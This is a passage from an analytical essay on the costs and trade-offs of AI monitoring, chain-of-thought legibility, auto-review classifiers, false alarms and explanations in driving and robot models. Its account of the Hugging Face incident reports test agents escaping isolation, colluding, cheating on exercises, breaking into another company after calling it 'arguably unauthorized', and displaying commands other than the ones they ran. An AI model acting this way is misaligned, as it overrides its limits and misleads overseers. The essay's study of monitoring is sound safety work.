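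Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 is compatible with Astra being much deeper than OpenAI's previous model. Redwood Research notes that open models have hardly become deeper since GPT-4, and that OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If the previous model had two thirds of GPT-4's depth and Astra has twice GPT-4's depth, Astra is three times as deep as its predecessor. Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause, but it doesn't know how deep Astra is.

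The two explanations also overlap. Recurrent depth is meant to let a model do more before it writes a token, so a gain in ability without written reasoning could come from the architecture. The link OpenAI found between this ability and control over the chain of thought therefore doesn't rule out architecture as a cause, but it does suggest that keeping networks shallow may not be enough. If better training alone lets models reason without writing it down, monitorability will keep falling even if developers avoid recurrent depth.

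### The price of keeping reasoning in text

Fortune reports that recurrent depth can make models considerably more efficient, but "considerably" is too vague for a buyer to estimate the savings. The best measured saving here is CODI's 60% on school arithmetic, in a model that would otherwise have written 31 tokens. Current models may write thousands of tokens for a task, so their percentage saving could be quite different.

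The saving depends on how many tokens the model avoids writing and how much more computation each remaining token takes. Suppose a model would write 3,000 tokens of reasoning at $15 per million, or 4.5 cents, and that prices rise in line with the computation per token. With latent reasoning, the same action would cost:

| Reduction in tokens | Same computation per token | 50% more computation per token |
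|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.8 cents | 2.7 cents |
| 30% | 3.2 cents | 4.7 cents |
| 10% | 4.1 cents | 6.1 cents |

In the best case for unwritten reasoning, keeping the reasoning in text costs an extra 2.7 cents per action, or $27,000 a day for a million actions. In the worst case, text is 1.6 cents cheaper per action. Both figures leave out training costs and anything the operator spends on decoding.

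Developers may also use latent reasoning to get better answers rather than to shorten the written reasoning. A looped model can still write a long chain of thought, and nostalgebraist noticed that Huginn seemed to gain more from doing so than the models it was compared with. This is weak evidence, because Arike found the results for those other models odd. If the benefits of looping and writing do add up, a developer who gives up loops loses some accuracy on hard tasks, and the table doesn't include that loss.

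We can't tell from Astra's shorter reasoning how much compute looping saves, because better training could also have shortened the reasoning. OpenAI could find out by training two smaller models, one with loops and one without, on the same data with the same amount of compute, then measuring how much compute each uses to reach the same accuracy. Running the monitorability tests on both would also show how much of Astra's decline in monitorability is likely to come from its architecture.

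## The cost of reading explanations

Keeping reasoning in text is worth the tokens only if a monitor or a person reads it in time to change what happens. An operator can have it read before the action, during the work or afterwards. This choice determines how long the agent waits, how much compute or staff time the reading takes, and which mistakes the reader can still prevent.

### Blocking, parallel and later checks

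A blocking check holds an action until a monitor or a person approves it. If the monitor needs 5 seconds, every action it checks takes 5 seconds longer, but a correct verdict can prevent the loss of a customer database.

A parallel check doesn't delay the agent, which keeps working while the monitor reads, but the monitor can stop only what the agent hasn't done yet. A monitor that needed ten seconds would have been too late to stop the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

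Reading a model's work while it is in progress is well suited to catching harm that builds up over many steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that works on one task for a long time. The monitor checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session to ask the user to take a closer look. When OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

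Reading explanations after the AI has acted can only prevent a mistake from being repeated, but it doesn't delay the action, and the operator can read a sample instead of every explanation.

The table compares the three for a million actions a day, using the earlier figure of 2.4 cents for a monitor to read 3,000 tokens.

| Check | Delay per action | Reading cost per day | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
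| Blocking | 5 seconds | $24,000 | The action itself |
| Parallel | None | $24,000 | The steps that follow |
| Later, 5% sample | None | $1,200 | Repetitions |

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal tool that reasons about whether content breaks a safety policy. OpenAI runs this tool in more than one way. For images and video, it blocks unsafe output during generation. In some other cases it runs in the background, so the user doesn't wait, and OpenAI can still step in if the tool finds a problem.

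### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access. Instead they exchanged messages and reached the internet through a service that supplies software packages, and they looked for ways to cheat on the exercises. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally exposed. On 11 July agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July.

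The agents wrote down much of this in their chains of thought. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. OpenAI's reasoning monitors covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI says it had focused this monitoring on internal coding rather than on research workloads. It had also switched off some other safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full hacking ability.

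OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This may somewhat overstate the monitors' performance, because OpenAI improved them during the investigation to detect the kinds of behaviour it had just found.

Staff also have to act on an alert. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board. On 27 June, OpenAI reports, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using the board, and the on-call staff advised that it need not be stopped. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also aims to notify them within 30 minutes of the problem surfacing, so up to an hour could pass before a pause. An hour is soon enough for an intrusion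 that takes days, but it is 400 times as long as the PocketOS deletion took.

A blocking check could have acted sooner. OpenAI already offered one, called auto-review, to its coding customers. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tested it on.

Reading the record afterwards was slow and expensive. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The team used roughly $400,000 in free API credits, or about $300 per transcript, though the credits also paid for experiments. Even so, it had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable".

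The record was also inaccurate in places. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent managed to run a different command from the one shown, always on a small scale. The commands shown would have misled a monitor that read nothing else, whether it read them before, during or after the attack.

### What developers spend

OpenAI says monitoring GPT-6 Astra's tool use for customers has a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. For monitoring its internal research, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes the company's estimate of "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored". OpenAI did not say how much of its total compute it monitors, so the total compute used for this monitoring is unknown. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers.

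In the running example, an explanation costs 4.5 cents to write, so an overhead of 20% would be 0.9 cents, or $9,000 a day for a million actions. A monitor that reads every token costs much more, at 2.4 cents. Prices only roughly reflect compute, but an operator who wants to spend 20% probably needs a cheaper monitor or has to read some actions less thoroughly.

In 2025, OpenAI reported that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. This may be more compute than the 20% figure, which is a share of only the compute being monitored. Most of the safety reasoning judged content against safety policies, such as those on biology or self-harm, rather than monitoring agents.

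Anthropic has shown how far the compute needed for such reading can fall. Its classifiers look for attempts to get dangerous help from a model, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. The first version added 23.7% to compute use. Its replacement, described in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, adds about 1%. An intermediate design, which read the user's messages together with the model's replies, cut successful attacks by more than half but needed 50% more compute. Anthropic then added a filter that needs very little compute because it reuses numbers the model has already computed while writing its reply. Only the exchanges that the filter flags go to the more compute-intensive classifier.

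The average cost of a two-stage check is

cost per action = filter + share flagged × full check

If the filter costs 0.1 cents per action and flags 8.5% of actions for a full check costing 2.4 cents, the average cost is 0.1 + 0.085 × 2.4, or about 0.3 cents per action. For a million actions a day, the operator pays about $3,000 a day instead of $24,000. This saving relies on the filter to flag harmful actions, since the full check doesn't run on any that the filter lets through.

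### Checking only risky actions

An operator can also leave harmless actions out of review. Coding agents often run in a sandbox, a restricted part of a computer where they can work without affecting anything outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex checks only the actions that would reach outside the sandbox. A separate agent approves or denies each of these based on what the user wanted and what the action might damage.

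In an illustrative snapshot of internal Codex use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and need no check. The reviewing agent approves 713 of the other 720 and denies 7. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stops to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have to answer all 720 requests. At 2.4 cents per check, reviewing the 720 actions costs about $17, while reviewing all 10,000 would cost $240.

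OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation lists destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage among those the feature should block. An agent's request to operate an app on the user's screen still goes to the user.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar division for its own coding agent. The agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project without one, because developers can review those edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions. A classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. The classifier first gives a one-word verdict, and it reasons at length only about actions that this verdict would block.

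In a test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone further than the user wanted, the classifier missed about nine (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A manager who asks an agent to tidy the cloud storage, for example, has not agreed to let it delete a customer database. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a lower miss rate of 7% on artificial attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had inserted into real coding sessions, but Anthropic had already strengthened the classifier against some of those attacks.

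Whether an action deserves a check depends on what could go wrong. Leaving false alarms aside, a check is worthwhile if

probability of harm × size of harm × share of harm caught > cost of the check

Suppose a wrong deletion does $10,000 of damage and either of two checks, a 2.4-cent monitor or a $5 human review, would catch 90% of wrong deletions. The monitor is worthwhile if more than one deletion in 375,000 is wrong, and the human review if more than one in 1,800 is. For a file edit that takes $1 of work to undo, the monitor is worthwhile only if more than 2.7% of edits are harmful, and the human review is never worthwhile because it costs more than undoing the edit.

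Selective checking depends on the sandbox boundary. Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review does not check what happens inside the sandbox, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent. The agents in the Hugging Face incident got out of their sandbox through a service that OpenAI had provided for them.

### A check that ignores the explanation

Anthropic's classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the agent's reasons, so that the agent can't talk it into approving an action. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, the classifier did worse on the cases where agents had overstepped. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to judge and contains less of the agent's framing.

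For this check, reading an explanation would have taken extra compute and made the verdict less accurate. The evidence is thin, because the test set is small and Anthropic added the explanations and the tool results at the same time. Some misbehavior also shows only in an agent's reasoning, such as deleting a database that really is unused in order to destroy evidence of an earlier mistake. Anthropic regards monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary.

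An operator deciding whether to pay for monitoring a model's reasoning as well as its actions needs to know how much the reasoning adds. Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish this difference, which they call uplift, along with the share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses. At least one leading developer has reported each of these, but none of the three developers they audited reports all five indicators they recommend.

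### The arithmetic of false alarms

Most flagged actions are harmless when harmful ones are rare, even if the monitor is good. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, and a person spends three minutes on each flag.

- Harmful actions flagged: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- Harmless actions flagged: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
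- Total: about 10,090 flags
- Human review: 10,090 × 3 ÷ 60 = about 504 hours

The company needs 21 people on duty at all times. At $30 an hour each, they cost about $15,000 a day. Only one flagged action in 112 is harmful, so the company spends $168 for each harmful action the monitor catches.

If only ten people are on duty, they have to cut their reading to about 86 seconds per flag or let the backlog grow by 264 hours of work a day. A blocking check holds up thousands of harmless actions in that backlog, while a parallel check lets harmful actions continue until someone reads their flags.

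Safer agents hardly reduce the work. If only 10 of the million actions are harmful, the monitor still raises about 10,000 flags, and each catch costs about $1,670. A lower false alarm rate makes far more difference:

| False alarm rate | Flags per day | Hours of review | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,089 | 504 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,090 | 54 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 190 | 9.5 | 47% |

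Developers can reduce false alarms by having a more careful monitor check the flags, but this also discards some real catches. Anthropic's second stage cut the false-alarm rate on real traffic from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of overstepping actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. It therefore removed about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the catches. In the example, this would leave about 500 false alarms and 80 catches, which take 29 hours to review. The company would save 475 hours, or about $14,300 a day, but let through ten more harmful actions. It would come out ahead if those actions did less than $1,430 of damage each on average, but not if one of them deleted a customer database.

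The same choice arises when a monitor looks for bugs. OpenAI can instruct its automatic code reviewer to report as many problems as possible or only those that are most critical and most likely to be real. OpenAI set targets for the tool's precision and speed because developers would not adopt a slow or imprecise one.

Some flags don't need human review. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try something safer. The system calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In OpenAI's snapshot, the agent found another way after four of the seven denials. If people reviewed only the remaining three-sevenths of flags, the 504 hours of review would fall to 216. The limit on repeated attempts matters because an agent with unlimited retries might find a harmful action that the check approves.

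### When an explanation makes checking easier

Verification burden is the cost of checking a piece of work divided by the cost of producing it. The seL4 operating-system kernel took about four person-years to write and about 20 to prove correct, so its burden was about five. In the running example, the burden is about 0.5 when a monitor does the checking and about 110 when a person does.

An agent can reduce the reviewer's work by including evidence that is quick to verify. For example, a reviewer would have to search the logs to check the claim "Nobody has used this database for 90 days", but can confirm it in seconds if the agent includes the log query and its result.

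Experiments suggest that people often don't check an explanation. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found across three sets of tasks that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. People did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations didn't improve their results further.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In five experiments, 731 participants looked for a maze's exit with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced blind agreement when the maze was hard and they made the AI's answer easier to check. When the explanations were hard to follow, people relied on the AI more. A larger payment for correct answers made them check more.

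Time pressure changes this balance. In a 2024 study, Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues gave people logic puzzles and found that some forms of AI help became more useful than others when time was short. People who tended to over-rely on the AI also used the help differently from those who didn't.

An operator can make people think before they agree with an AI, but they may resent it. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues made some people wait for the AI's suggestion or decide for themselves before they saw it. These people followed wrong suggestions less often than people who only got an explanation, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

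### Approving without reading

These findings apply to everyday use of coding agents, which often ask for approval. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission prompts, and later reported 97%. These rates don't prove that users aren't reading the prompts, because careful readers would also accept nearly all of them if nearly all the actions were safe.

A controlled study is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company, which gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through the session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run whatever the tester chose.

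Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed, so adding a person to the classifier would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, while interrupting that person for every prompt.

The share of dangerous commands that people refused also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the rate in OpenAI's snapshot, a user who approved everything by hand would reach 50 prompts after about 700 actions.

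The testers had less reason to be careful than someone whose own database was at risk, and the maze experiments suggest that this matters. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. The study measured whether people stopped a bad command, not whether a good explanation would have helped them stop it.

Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and a language model judged the harm.

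Frequent prompts can also lead people to remove the protection. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal users let the agent run any command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. An operator who prompts users before every action may therefore have less oversight than one who prompts them before only a few.

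Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single command. Some of these rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that people pay attention to what the plans contain. For the storage clean-up, the agent could present one plan listing every database it intends to delete, the evidence that each is unused, and whether a tested backup exists. Spending three minutes on that plan would take the manager as long as glancing at 36 separate prompts for five seconds each.

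An agent's plan covers only what the agent expects to do. If the agent later finds another database to delete, the software should block that deletion until the manager has seen it. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems even when the classifier is on.

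## Acting in real time

An AI agent can wait for a reviewer before deleting a database, since the database stays as it is, but a self-driving car keeps moving during a review. At 50 km/h, it would travel 69 metres during a five-second check. Blocking an action isn't always safe either, because a car prevented from braking keeps going at the same speed.

### What fits into a tenth of a second

A car or robot runs a control loop in which it reads its sensors, decides what to do, sends commands to the steering, brakes or motors, and repeats. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) gives 100 milliseconds as the typical limit for one decision by a driving model. Each decision is a planned path for the next 6.4 seconds, which a simpler controller can follow until a newer plan arrives. If a decision is late, the car keeps following the previous plan, which is based on an older view of the road.

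Alpamayo-R1 is a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and text and produces movements. It also writes a short reason for each one. On a powerful graphics processor, one decision takes 99 milliseconds:

- Converting the camera images: 3.4 ms
- Reading the result: 16.5 ms
- Writing 40 tokens of reasoning: 70 ms
- Planning the path: 8.8 ms

Without the reasoning, the same decision takes 29 milliseconds. That leaves 71 milliseconds for words, and how many fit depends on how fast the hardware generates them.

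| Tokens written per second | Tokens that fit in 71 ms | Time to write 40 tokens | Distance travelled meanwhile at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4 seconds | 56 m |
| 100 | 7 | 0.4 seconds | 5.6 m |
| 570 (Alpamayo-R1) | 40 | 0.07 seconds | 1 m |

The slowest row is realistic. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the public version of the model on a desktop AI computer in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*. It wrote about 10 tokens a second and needed about 4 seconds to make a whole decision. On such hardware, the model should spend no time explaining because the deadline is too short, as in the earlier example of an agent with two seconds to act.

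### Stating a cause before the manoeuvre

NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 on 700,000 video clips labelled with short explanations that link a driving decision to something visible, such as moving right to avoid construction barriers. The model writes a similar explanation and then plans the path.

To meet the deadline while keeping the words, the designers changed how the model produces the path. Writing the path as 127 tokens would take 222 milliseconds and bring the total to 312. Alpamayo-R1 instead starts from a random path and refines all of it at once, in five quick steps.

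NVIDIA compared the model with one trained to produce only paths. It measured the average distance between the best of six planned paths and the path the human driver took over the next six seconds. With reasoning, this distance fell from 0.834 to 0.794 metres (5%) in ordinary scenes and from 0.994 to 0.868 metres (13%) in difficult ones. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the car left the road 11% of the time with reasoning and 17% without. It came too close to other road users 3% of the time instead of 4%, a difference of about one scenario. Of the two simulation results, only the reduction in leaving the road is convincing, because the margins of error are two to three percentage points.

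A model that plans only paths could use the 70 milliseconds to update its plan three times as often, or a developer could use the time to run a bigger network. In a separate comparison, NVIDIA cut the gap by 11% by going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Reasoning isn't essential for good results in NVIDIA's simulator. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-only model with 68 million parameters that scores higher there than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, which are more than a hundred times as large.

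NVIDIA has since split the work between large and small models. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo2 Super* (2026) describes a model, released in August, whose language part has 32 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* calls the larger Alpamayo models teachers that run in the cloud, which developers can use to train compact models for vehicles. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces one compact model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, which has 2 billion parameters and writes reasoning only when needed. An AI-generated summary published with the announcement says this model takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to get from camera image to path on NVIDIA's in-car computer, well over the 100 milliseconds NVIDIA called typical a year earlier. A car moving at 50 km/h covers 2.2 to 2.6 metres in that time.

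Reasoning only when needed saves compute on empty roads, but the model itself determines when reasoning is needed. If it fails to detect a pedestrian and so classifies the scene as routine, it may write no reasoning in the case that an investigator would most want explained.

Other ways to save time take less information away from the reader. When Alpamayo 1 proposes several paths, it normally writes a separate reason for each. Jeon and colleagues had it write one reason for all six paths. Together with faster path planning, this cut the time from 13.3 seconds to 4.1. The gap to the human driver's path grew only from 0.725 to 0.743 metres, and the simulated car drove slightly further before its first failure. But because all six paths have the same explanation, a reader can't learn from it why the car took one path and not another.

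z-lab's *Alpamayo 1 (R1)*, an add-on for the same model, gives up nothing that a reader would notice. A small network drafts several tokens at once and the main model checks them in a single pass. The main model would have been equally likely to write the same text on its own, only more slowly.

### Whether the car does what it says

When a passenger or monitor reads "nudge left", the car needs to go left. NVIDIA tested for this by converting each planned path into simple manoeuvres and comparing them with the decision stated in the text. A plan counted as a match only if both its steering and its change of speed agreed with that decision.

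| Training | Quality of reasoning (0 to 5) | Match between reasoning and path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating labelled examples | 3.1 | 62% |
| Also rewarding good reasoning | 4.5 | 53% |
| Also rewarding a match | 4.5 | 85% |

Rewarding only the reasoning produced explanations that read better but matched the driving less well. NVIDIA now has a model called AlpaJudge that grades reasoning, and the company suggests using the grades as training rewards. A developer who does this should also measure how well the explanations match the driving.

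Independent tests are less encouraging. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) checked whether models went to the side they had named. It also measured how much more a model's path moved when its reasoning was edited before planning than when the reasoning was harmlessly reworded.

| Model | Went to the stated side | Shift when the text gives a different decision | Shift when the text is deleted | Shift when the cameras are blanked |
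|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 (89%) | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.64 m | 0.01 m | 3.28 m |

For the two Alpamayo models, the stated side predicted which way the car would go no better than a coin toss. The test may be somewhat too strict, because many of the stated manoeuvres are small nudges within a lane, and a bend in the road could carry the car to the other side. The version of Alpamayo-R1 tested also lacked the training that had raised NVIDIA's match to 85%. But Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning and scored no better.

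AutoVLA shows that an explanation can predict an action without controlling it. The car nearly always goes to the side named in its explanation, but giving it a different decision moves its path by only 26 centimetres. The explanation is therefore good enough to tell a passenger what comes next, but much less useful to an operator who hopes to steer the car by correcting its reasoning.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo-1.5 reasons for conflicting manoeuvres, and its path did not change in the one scene they tried. They also asked 13 models what had caused the car's behaviour and what would change it. Skill at answering was unrelated to skill at planning paths (a correlation of −0.1). Training Alpamayo-1.5 to drive seems to have made it worse at explaining driving. It answered 37% of the questions correctly, compared with 71% for a general-purpose model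 from the same family as its language part. Random guessing would have scored 46%, so some of the shortfall may come from answers in the wrong format, which counted as errors.

### Robots that think in words

A robot arm on a table often has a looser deadline than a car, because it can stop between movements without hitting anything. Its designers can let it write more words before it moves, though the delays add up quickly.

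*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) introduced a robot model that, before every movement, writes out its plan, its current subtask and what it sees. This raised the tokens per movement from 7 to 350. At 100 tokens a second, the robot would slow from 14 movements a second to one every 3.5 seconds.

Most of that text hardly changes from one movement to the next, so the designers kept the high-level parts fixed for several steps. This saves time because a transformer reads old text much faster than it writes new text. For example, if 300 of the 350 tokens describe the overall plan and the robot rewrites them every tenth step, it writes an average of 50 + 300 ÷ 10 = 80 tokens per movement, but it still stalls on every tenth step. The designers' second method avoids the stall by running two copies of the model, one to keep updating the plan and one to move the robot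 using the latest version. *Fast ECoT* (2025) also reuses earlier reasoning and writes some of the new parts in parallel, without retraining the model.

Reused text can be out of date. If someone removes a cup while the robot is following an old plan, the explanation may still mention the cup when the robot reaches for where it was.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports a "sizable improvement" in progress on multi-step tasks when Google's robot model generates written thoughts before it moves. Given the goal of sorting clothes, the model writes a short instruction, such as moving the gripper left towards the clothes, and then carries it out. This helps because the language part can already interpret goals, and turning a short instruction into a movement is easy to learn. Like a legible path, the text also shows an onlooker what the robot is about to do. It gives little explanation of why,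 so a person could catch a wrong movement but might not notice that the robot had misinterpreted the task.

### Acting first and explaining afterwards

In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the carmaker Li Auto asked whether a model needs to explain an action before taking it. They trained models to write an explanation before the action, after it, or not at all. The driving score below combines missed and mistaken directions, and 100% is perfect.

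| Order | Choosing a direction (car) | Tasks completed (robot arm) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73.5% | 62.0% |
| Explanation, then action | 72.1% | 67.1% |
| Action, then explanation | 74.5% | 69.2% |

Writing the action before the explanation worked best on both tasks. The explanation can't have helped with an action that came before it, so the benefit probably comes from training, where learning to explain also improves how the model interprets a scene. When the model is in use, the software can carry out the action as soon as the model has written it, so the explanation adds no delay.

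The advantage depends on the model. A weaker version of the driving model improved from 63.7% to 68.9% when it explained first. The strong version also did slightly better explaining first than not explaining at all (73.9%) once the researchers made the training explanations more concise and better organised.

Lin and colleagues also replaced the model's reasoning with a false account before it chose a direction, which lowered its score from 72.1% to 11.8%. The words controlled the choice in this system, unlike in Alpamayo, so a monitor that corrected a bad explanation could have corrected the action too. But any mistake in the text could also lead to a bad action. The words mattered far less for detailed paths, where false reasoning raised the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres.

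If the model acts before it explains, bad reasoning can't mislead it, but nobody can correct the action by correcting the explanation. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that some driving models produce the text and the path separately from the same camera data, because wordy reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. In those models too, nothing guarantees that the text describes the real cause of the action.

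### When to tell the passenger

Passengers care about timing for a different reason, since they mostly want to know what the car is doing. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) describes an experiment in which 32 people in a driving simulator each tried four versions of an automated car: one that gave no explanation, one that explained before acting, one that explained afterwards, and one that explained and then asked for permission.

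| Compared with no explanation | Trust | Anxiety | Mental workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation before acting | Higher | No significant change | No significant change |
| Explanation after acting | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Explanation and request for permission | No significant change | No significant change | Higher, but not significantly |

People also preferred the car that explained before acting. This fits earlier studies. Koo and colleagues and Forster and colleagues found that explanations given before an action raised trust, while Körber and colleagues found no increase in trust from explanations given afterwards. The experiment had only 32 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on anxiety or workload.

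Of the four arrangements, only asking for permission let the passenger stop the car's action, and it brought none of the measured benefits. It could still be useful, because the experiment measured how people felt, not whether they caught mistakes. A carmaker that judged its explanations by passengers' trust would drop the request for permission, and passengers would lose their only means of oversight.

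There may also be too little time to explain an action aloud before taking it. Ten words take about four seconds to say, and Alpamayo-R1 plans only 6.4 seconds ahead. A car can announce a lane change before making it, but when it brakes for a child who has run into the road, it can explain only afterwards.

### A fast controller under a slow reasoner

Many designs avoid the deadline by having a large model plan what to do at most a few times a second, while a small controller keeps the machine moving between plans.

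*LaST0* (2026) gives timings for a robot built this way. One pass of its slow reasoning part takes about 79 milliseconds, and one pass of its fast controller takes about 45. If the robot reasons once for every four movements, each movement averages (79 + 4 × 45) ÷ 4 ≈ 65 milliseconds, or about 15 movements a second. Reasoning before every movement would take 124 milliseconds and allow only about eight movements a second. The robot reaches this speed partly because its reasoning is latent, which means it produces no text that people could read.

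*Leap-VLA* (2026) trains its slow part to explain its reasoning in text, but the operator can turn the text off in use. The fast controller receives the same input either way, so the text can't delay or change a movement. A separate check, trained on the same explanations, still blocks the movement when the instruction doesn't fit the scene, for instance if someone asks for a cup that isn't there.

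General-purpose models can also control robots directly if each decision covers many movements. In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), the one successful attempt at watering a simulated plant used 164 simulator calls to run 12,536 control steps, about 76 per call. An explanation before each call could have let a reviewer stop the whole batch of movements, but it would not have covered anything that went wrong during the batch.

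Jeon and colleagues point out that cars often run a slow reasoning model alongside a lightweight driving model. With a delay of four seconds, the reasoning model can still flag a problem with an overtaking manoeuvre planned for the next straight, but it is too slow to do so for an emergency stop. The operator therefore gets no advance explanation of the fastest actions, which are often the most dangerous.

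### Explanations prepared in advance

A developer can also write the explanations before the car drives. Suppose the model has a list of 200 sentences, such as "Braking for a pedestrian on the crossing", each with a one-token code. At Alpamayo-R1's speed, choosing a sentence takes less than 2 milliseconds instead of 70. People can review the list for as long as they like, and a short program can check each code against rules they have approved, such as no overtaking near a school. The check is fast enough to run inside the control loop, so it can still stop an action, but only for reasons someone anticipated.

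A fixed list of sentences is least likely to contain the right one in difficult scenes, which is where reasoning improved Alpamayo-R1's paths most. The model could also pick a sentence that sounds right but has nothing to do with its decision. The developer would have to test for that as Manalu and colleagues did, by checking whether the car does what the sentence says and whether the choice changes when the supposed cause disappears.

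### Recording now and explaining later

If nothing can be read before the car acts, the car can still save its camera images, its planned paths and any reasoning it wrote. NVIDIA suggests using such reasoning to find out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or movement, and to compare the model in the car with a larger teacher model. The teacher's explanation can show that the smaller model should have noticed a cyclist, but not why the smaller model kept going, because the teacher is a different network.

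Rerunning the car's own model on the recording gives better evidence. Manalu and colleagues digitally removed objects cited as reasons in the models' output, such as a stopped truck, and reran the models. In the scenes they tested, the removed object no longer appeared in the new reasoning, but the new path did not always match that reasoning. An investigator has hours to run this test and can repeat it for every object in the scene.

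The investigator can't undo the crash, but thousands of cars may run the same model. If the recording shows that the model overlooks cyclists at dusk, the operator can keep the rest of the fleet off the road that evening.

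## Who pays, who benefits, and the pressure to cut

Whoever pays for an explanation of an AI's actions often gets only part of its value, and so may sensibly spend less than it is worth to everyone together. For example, a carmaker pays to record what its driving model does and for any reasoning the model writes. If a recording shows that the model overlooks cyclists at dusk, every cyclist the fleet meets from then on is safer because of that lesson, without having paid for it.

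### Who gets what

A company that runs an agent on a commercial model pays for the chain-of-thought tokens and waits longer for results, but only the model's developer can read the full text and use it to find faults in the model. If a monitor stops the agent from wrongly deleting the company's customer database, the company benefits, and so do the customers whose orders and addresses are in it.

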